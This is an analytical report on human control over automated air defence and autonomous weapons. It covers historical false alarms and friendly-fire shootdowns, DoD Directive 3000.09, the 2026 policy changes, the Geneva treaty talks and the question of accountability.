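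*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counts the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. The inquiry's findings remain unpublished, so it is still unclear whether the jets' transponders were on, what the pilot saw and who authorised him to fire.

Kuwait's defenders had just failed in the opposite way. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. No radar had detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigators recommended no discipline, according to ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026). After such a miss, people tend to fire on weaker evidence, which makes the next false label more dangerous.

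### False alarms that people stopped

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile.

In June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. NORAD's communications computer continually sent other headquarters test messages with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose own sensors showed no attack. The missile counts also differed between headquarters in ways that were inconsistent with a real attack.

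In both cases, people obtained evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment. A second screen fed by the same computer would have shown the same false attack.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but missiles so far away would still have been below their horizon. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds.

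Petrov's judgement rested mainly on what he thought the United States would do. His reasoning was good, but it would have failed against a small first strike. Most of what is known about his reasons comes from interviews he gave years later, while there are official reconstructions of the American alarms.

The NORAD officers could make telephone calls, and Petrov reported to others who would make the decision. None of them had to assume that a missile would hit their own post within a minute, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they would die if they waited.

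### Where each check failed or worked

| Case | Sensor or clock | Fusion and links | Identification | Time | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correct | Possible confusion of track numbers | Airliner taken for a fighter | About 7 minutes from take-off | Crew misread the data |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock 0.34 s off | None reported | No track to identify | None for the crew | Officials set no limit on running time |
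| Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply | No direct link to headquarters | Jet labelled a missile | About 1 minute | Crew accepted the label |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Bearing over 100° off | Message did not get through | Airliner taken for a missile | Under 3 minutes from take-off | Operator fired without approval |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF faults, less radar coverage | Link 16 faults | "Unknown", then missile | Enough, according to the Navy | Captain fired, nobody stopped him |
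| F-15Es, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Reportedly declared hostile | Unpublished | Pilot reportedly fired |
| NORAD, 1979 | Correct | Exercise data in live computer | False mass attack | Minutes | Officers asked the stations |
| NORAD, 1980 | Correct | Faulty chip | False missile counts | Minutes | Officers telephoned NORAD |
| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | No radar confirmation | False attack by five missiles | Minutes | Officer doubted the system |

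Replacing the fixed rules with learned models would leave many of these weaknesses in place. A learned classifier on the Iranian launcher would have received the same false bearing. On Gettysburg, it might have repeated the operators' mistake. If engineers had trained it on recordings in which IFF worked, it would have learned that a missing IFF reply strongly suggests an enemy, and it would have kept making that inference after the equipment failed. Its confidence score could have been far too high that night even if it had been well calibrated on the test data.

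Showing the condition of each input beside the label would help with either kind of software. An operator who reads "hostile, IFF faulty since 18:00" has a reason to ask for another source. The IFF equipment could be tested continuously using replies from aircraft whose identity is already certain, such as those that have just left the carrier.

Learned models would make accidents harder to investigate. After Dhahran, GAO's staff could verify the Army's explanation by examining individual machine instructions, and they checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. With a neural network, investigators could replay the recorded data and reproduce a wrong label, but they might never find a similar instruction to correct. They could only vary the input to see what changed the label. Such tests require a complete recording of the model's input and of which version was running.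 Patriot had no internal recorder in 1991, and the American commanders considered an external one a risk.

### Corrections that leave no record

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often people correct a machine. Suppose a system wrongly labels 1,000 aircraft as hostile, and crews reject 995 of those labels but fire on the other five aircraft. Investigators would examine only those five cases and find that human judgement had failed in every one, although crews had been right 99.5% of the time. They would find the same five failures if the system had mislabelled only ten aircraft and crews had rejected half of the labels.

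Bode and Watts use a few air defence accidents to argue that air defence practice has set a norm of reduced human control. The accidents show how control can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of engagements in which it does.

Some correct decisions are on record only because an accident happened nearby. The crew of USS Sides judged Flight 655 harmless, which the public knows only because Vincennes destroyed the aircraft. Gettysburg's crew also tracked a third friendly jet and did not fire, but the military's first announcement left this out. The Register quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, run into a room shouting "Don't shoot!"

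The nuclear false alarms have the opposite bias. People remember them because the officers were right and the stakes were enormous, while an operator who correctly relabels an airliner on an ordinary day gets little attention. Armed forces could count those cases too if their software logged every label that a crew changed and someone later checked whether the crew or the software had been right. The log would also have to include labels that crews wrongly changed from hostile to friendly. These errors may be discovered only when a missile or drone hits its target.

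## Rules on human control and the dispute over them

The main published rules call for an "appropriate" amount of human judgement, but none requires a person to approve every shot an air defence weapon fires. The American rule makes autonomous weapons easier to field if they defend against sudden or massed attacks. States have debated a binding treaty in Geneva for more than a decade, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate one. They disagree about whether a person must judge each target or may instead decide beforehand what a weapon can fire at, where and for how long.

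### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons by American forces. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous, even though its crew can stop it.

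The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats called the phrase deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive's first version, from 2012, did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

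Other requirements are more concrete. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input. Its display must give clear feedback on the state of the system, which the crew of USS Gettysburg lacked when their IFF equipment failed.

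Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials approve the weapon before development and three approve it again before forces receive it. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one by one. The exemption covers the defence of staffed installations and of ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board, and the weapon itself may be elsewhere on the network. The testing rules, the limits on time and area and the standard of human judgement still apply, and officials have to record why the weapon qualifies.

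The exemption covers only "local defense" against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. A battery guarding an air base fits this easily, but a network defending a continent does not. If Golden Dome ever fires by itself, its designers may have to seek the senior review or argue that each battery defends its own site. A missile is clearly equipment, but an airliner is equipment with people inside, and the weapon can treat it as a missile if it is mislabelled.

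The exemption also affects upgrades. If engineers substantially change the algorithms of a weapon that passed the senior review, the weapon needs another review. An exempt weapon never had the first review, so engineers could replace its fixed rules with a learned classifier through ordinary procurement, provided the weapon still has a supervisor and the same defensive job. The services would still have to test the change.

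The semi-autonomous category has an unclear boundary too. The Pentagon gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a target group. Just Security raises the case of a tank formation that scatters before the weapon arrives. In air defence, an operator might select eight drones that then split up around a hill, and nine objects might appear on the other side. A weapon that engaged all nine would have selected at least one target by itself.

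Outsiders cannot tell how strict the senior review is. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2023 an official said that the process had started but that he could not discuss it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for open reviews and few waivers, and objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

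### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and no newer one had become public by early December. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so unpublished rules may differ.

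NSPM-11 calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop can do both, so this definition does not require anyone's approval before the system acts.

The Pentagon's manual on choosing targets has moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The manual describes current practice as human in the loop, and describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a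 human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing the present and the manual describes a possible future. The official's remark about AI does not cover weapons that fire automatically under fixed rules.

In a memo of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment. Lawyers should review such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo speeds up the supply of weapons but leaves the rules on their operational use unchanged. It also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk.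 This saves work with a conventional gun, but for a learned classifier, a move from a desert to a coast full of seabirds can be a material change even if every part is identical.

In October 2026, GAO published an audit of how well ten military AI projects followed the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. The audit shows that a project can have a policy but nobody assigned to carry it out. It cannot show how common such gaps are, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten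 were at an early stage.

Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

### Which rules cover cyber defence

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across the ministry, not only in weapons. British policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American standard. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The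 principles are political commitments, and no NATO body can punish a member for ignoring them.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The drone network that Germany's civilian air traffic control company is planning may well fall under the Act, while a similar network run by the German armed forces would not.

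| Text | Status | Weapons that fire automatically | Automated cyber responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Covered | Excluded |
| US responsible-AI principles | Policy memo | Covered if they use AI | Covered if they use AI |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding within the ministry | Covered if they use AI | Covered if they use AI |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Covered if they use AI | Covered if they use AI |
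| EU AI Act | Law | Excluded if purely military | Excluded if purely military |
| Geneva talks | No agreed instrument | Under discussion | Not the subject of the talks |

Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes "cyberspace capabilities" and systems that are not weapons. A program that cuts off a radar after a false alarm therefore needs no senior review, although it could disable a battery as completely as an enemy attack would. The general AI principles apply, but they do not limit what the program may disconnect. That limit has to come from the air defence's own rules, such as the approved list of actions suggested earlier.

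Software that combines sensor data is also hard to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs which fuse sensor feeds, select targets and decide when to strike should count as a weapon system in their own right. This definition would suit air defence, where officers often rely on a label from such software when giving approval. But it could also cover ordinary tracking software, and reviewers tend to examine few programs closely when they have to review all of them.

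### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The convention's group of experts on autonomous weapons met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September. In September 128 states agreed on a text that defines such weapons, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

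The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the closed meetings, that American and Russian delegates had first weakened the text. Two Ukrainian summaries of that report, UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* and Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, both say the text lost requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a clause on ethics, and a duty for a person to verify a military target identified by AI before a strike. According to Главком, the changes took about 15 hours on the last day. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each, twice as many as others, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

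If the deleted duty to verify targets had applied to interceptors, it would have ruled out automatic mode for any weapon that relies on a learned classifier, even against a missile too fast for anyone to check. The drafters may have been thinking only of attacks on ground targets. The press accounts mention no exception for defensive weapons like the one in the American directive.

The experts' final report set out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to turn these elements into a binding protocol within a year. The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United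 States did not support binding rules, while more than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The conference agreed to two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Supporters could try to negotiate outside the convention so that no single state has a veto, but the countries that build most of the weapons might then not join the treaty.

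The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A naval gun that fires only at incoming missiles would probably be allowed under restrictions. The same gun with a learned classifier might count as unpredictable if nobody could show how it behaves outside its training data. Under such a treaty, test results would help determine whether a weapon is legal.

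### Bode and Watts on meaningless control

Diplomats in Geneva mostly discuss future weapons, but Bode and Watts argue that existing air defences have already set a standard that nobody openly agreed to. At least 89 armed forces use such systems. Most states do not regard them as a problem because they assume strict operating limits keep the systems under human control.

To test this assumption, Bode and Watts recorded which functions each system in their worldwide catalogue of 28, mentioned earlier, can perform automatically. They then examined four systems involved in failures: those that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and the Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft.

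Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. First, the operator in a given engagement may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast and the task too complex and demanding. Second, each new automatic function over the decades has left people with less to decide. Operators have gone from controlling the weapon to supervising it, a role that Bode and Watts call minimal but impossibly complex. Armed forces accepted each step as normal, so by the time diplomats write "meaningful human control" into a treaty, the phrase may have come to mean a person watching a screen.

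Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control over a specific target. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. The operator must also be able to abort the attack. They want states to write these conditions into international law as binding limits on all weapons. They consider training necessary but not sufficient.

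The three conditions work well as a checklist for the accidents. Patriot crews in 2003 did not know how broad the system's criteria were for labelling an object a missile. Gettysburg's crew misunderstood the situation because they thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The operator who shot down Flight 752 had no second source to check his launcher's false bearing against.

The historical claim is weaker because neither a catalogue of what systems can do nor four failures can show how often crews use automatic modes. Flight 655 also fits the argument poorly, since the crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data. The catalogue is still good evidence that automatic modes are widespread, and Hawley's account of the Patriot crews independently supports the claim that operators have become supervisors.

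Applied strictly, the third condition would rule out automatic fire at the fastest missiles, because there is no time for anyone to scrutinise the choice. Bode and Watts accept that human control over specific decisions has limits, but they consider that control essentially meaningless once their conditions are breached. Defenders of automatic mode have their best argument in the case of the fastest missiles.

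### When waiting for a person costs lives

Suppose 20 missiles arrive at a base within one minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. The operator can approve six engagements. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, about five missiles are stopped and 15 get through. With automatic fire, 16 are stopped and four get through. The operator could approve all 20 at once, but would then no longer be judging each target.

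People who insist on human approval in such a case have to accept the deaths of those under the other 11 missiles, though they may reply that automatic fire can kill people too. Which risk is greater depends mainly on what else is in the sky.

The Scud at Dhahran killed 28 people and the missiles fired at Flight 752 killed 176. Take these as the costs of the two possible mistakes, and assume that a missile left alone always hits and an aircraft fired upon is always destroyed. If *p* is the probability that the track is hostile and nobody has time to learn more, firing costs fewer lives on average when

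28*p* > 176(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 86%. In the earlier example with 1% of tracks hostile, two sensors that both indicated "hostile" gave a probability of at most 80%, so the system should hold fire. Where half the tracks were hostile, a single sensor gave 95%, and it should fire.

Closing the airspace changes the result even more. If the only harmless aircraft in the area are friendly jets with two people on board, the threshold falls from 86% to about 7%. A government that wants to use automatic mode therefore has a strong duty to keep airliners away first, which Iran failed to do in 2020.

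The formula leaves out important factors, such as the chance that a mistake starts a war. The law of war also does not allow commanders to decide only by comparing expected deaths. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, though less is feasible in 30 seconds than in 30 minutes. But any automatic system contains such a threshold, and it is better for a commander to choose it openly than for a programmer to do so without knowing what aircraft will be nearby.

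### Control before the attack

A commander can exercise control by limiting the place, time and type of target. For example, she might permit automatic fire for 30 minutes, inside a circle of 20 kilometres that is closed to other aircraft, and only at tracks faster than 600 metres a second. Airliners fly at about 250 metres a second, so the rule protects them however a classifier labels them. The rule also fits the time a person has to decide. In the earlier example, a person had 81 seconds to judge a missile flying at 250 metres a second and no time to judge one flying at 700.

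Directive 3000.09 reflects this idea by requiring engagements to stay within an intended time and area. The advantage is that the commander decides in calm conditions, with lawyers and engineers at hand, and others can inspect the decision.

Limits of this kind can also fail. Patriot's designers set its criteria for radar-homing missiles in advance, but a British Tornado met them. At Dhahran the battery ran far longer than its designers had expected. A limit that depends on a learned model is much weaker than one that depends on speed. If the rule permits fire at "anything the classifier identifies as a missile", the model sets the boundary and the commander cannot know exactly where it lies.

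Bode and Watts accept that technical design and operating limits are part of meaningful control, but they think the decisive part is the interaction between person and machine at the moment of use. They are right that conditions change, since the circle may be empty at 14:00 and contain a lost airliner at 14:20.

The two positions are closer than they seem. In automatic mode, an operator cannot judge each target in time but can monitor the assumptions behind the limits: that the airspace is closed, IFF works and the 30 minutes have not run out. If one of them fails, the operator can switch automatic mode off. Operators have time to do this, and crews can practise it.

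The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini take a position between the two. They argue that the level of human control should vary with the weapon and its use. The default would be a high level, and lower levels would need exceptions agreed by states. Those who want less control would therefore have to justify it, whereas the standard of "appropriate" judgement leaves the choice to each armed force. Defence against incoming missiles and shells is the obvious candidate for an exception, but the exception would be hard to keep narrow because a weapon built to stop missiles can often shoot down aircraft as well.

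### Who answers for a mistake

If a battery in automatic mode shoots down an airliner because its classifier labelled the airliner a missile, four people or organisations might be held responsible.

| Who | What they decided | When they would be to blame | Why it may be hard to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | To use automatic mode, and its limits | Airliners were known to be in the zone | The commander relied on official test results |
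| Operator | Whether to intervene | The screen showed the error in time to act | There were only seconds, or no contrary evidence |
| Developer | Training data, tests and thresholds | The team knew of the weakness and hid it | No single choice explains the wrong label |
| Supplier | What to sell, and with what warnings | The product did not match its description | Contracts and test data are secret |

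American policy places responsibility mainly on the military side. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable at every level. These texts settle easy cases, such as a commander who ignores a warning, but they do not settle who is responsible when everyone took reasonable care and the model still failed. Just Security raises a similar doubt with its example of a scattered tank formation, where it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike on a later one.

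War crimes convictions generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. An operator who honestly believed a false label has none of these, so would be hard to convict. Human Rights Watch and its partners therefore warn that autonomous weapons erode accountability.

Suppliers can be hard to hold liable even in a civil court. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) an American appeals court dismissed the case because the law shields both the government and its contractors from claims arising from combat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The state can compensate victims without proving anyone's guilt, but such payments give the people who chose the training data or the threshold little reason to be more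 careful.

Responsibility is easier to assign if the armed force settles it before an incident. One named officer could sign for the limits on automatic mode, another for the decision that the tests were good enough, and the supplier could sign a list of known weaknesses. An operator who had only a few seconds to decide should rarely carry most of the blame, since others designed the job.

### Suppliers that restrict how their models are used

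Some AI companies want a say in how armed forces use their products. According to Just Security, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute in February 2026, partly over the use of Anthropic's language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's account does not connect the dispute with missile defence.

NSPM-11 followed four months later and did not name any company. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

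A switch that lets a supplier turn off the software differs from a contract that restricts its use. An air defence can hardly accept such a switch, because the supplier, or an intruder in its network, could blind the defence during an attack. The rule against unapproved changes is also technically sound, because an update can change a classifier's false alarm rate, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

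Restrictions in a contract are more debatable. One argument for them is that a supplier often knows best where a model fails. A supplier that has tested a language model only as an aid for analysts can use a clause against firing weapons with it to warn the buyer that this use is untested. The argument against them is that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for national defence. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a network that combined products from ten suppliers might have to follow ten sets of rules.

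The wording of such a clause could matter a great deal in air defence. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes a supervised battery in automatic mode, but many people would call a weapon "fully autonomous" only if nobody watches it. The two sides could therefore sign a contract that bans "fully autonomous weapons" and only later discover that they disagree about whether a base may use the model against a missile salvo. They could avoid this by listing the permitted functions, such as sorting radar tracks or recommending an interceptor, and stating for each one whether a person has to approve the result before a weapon fires.
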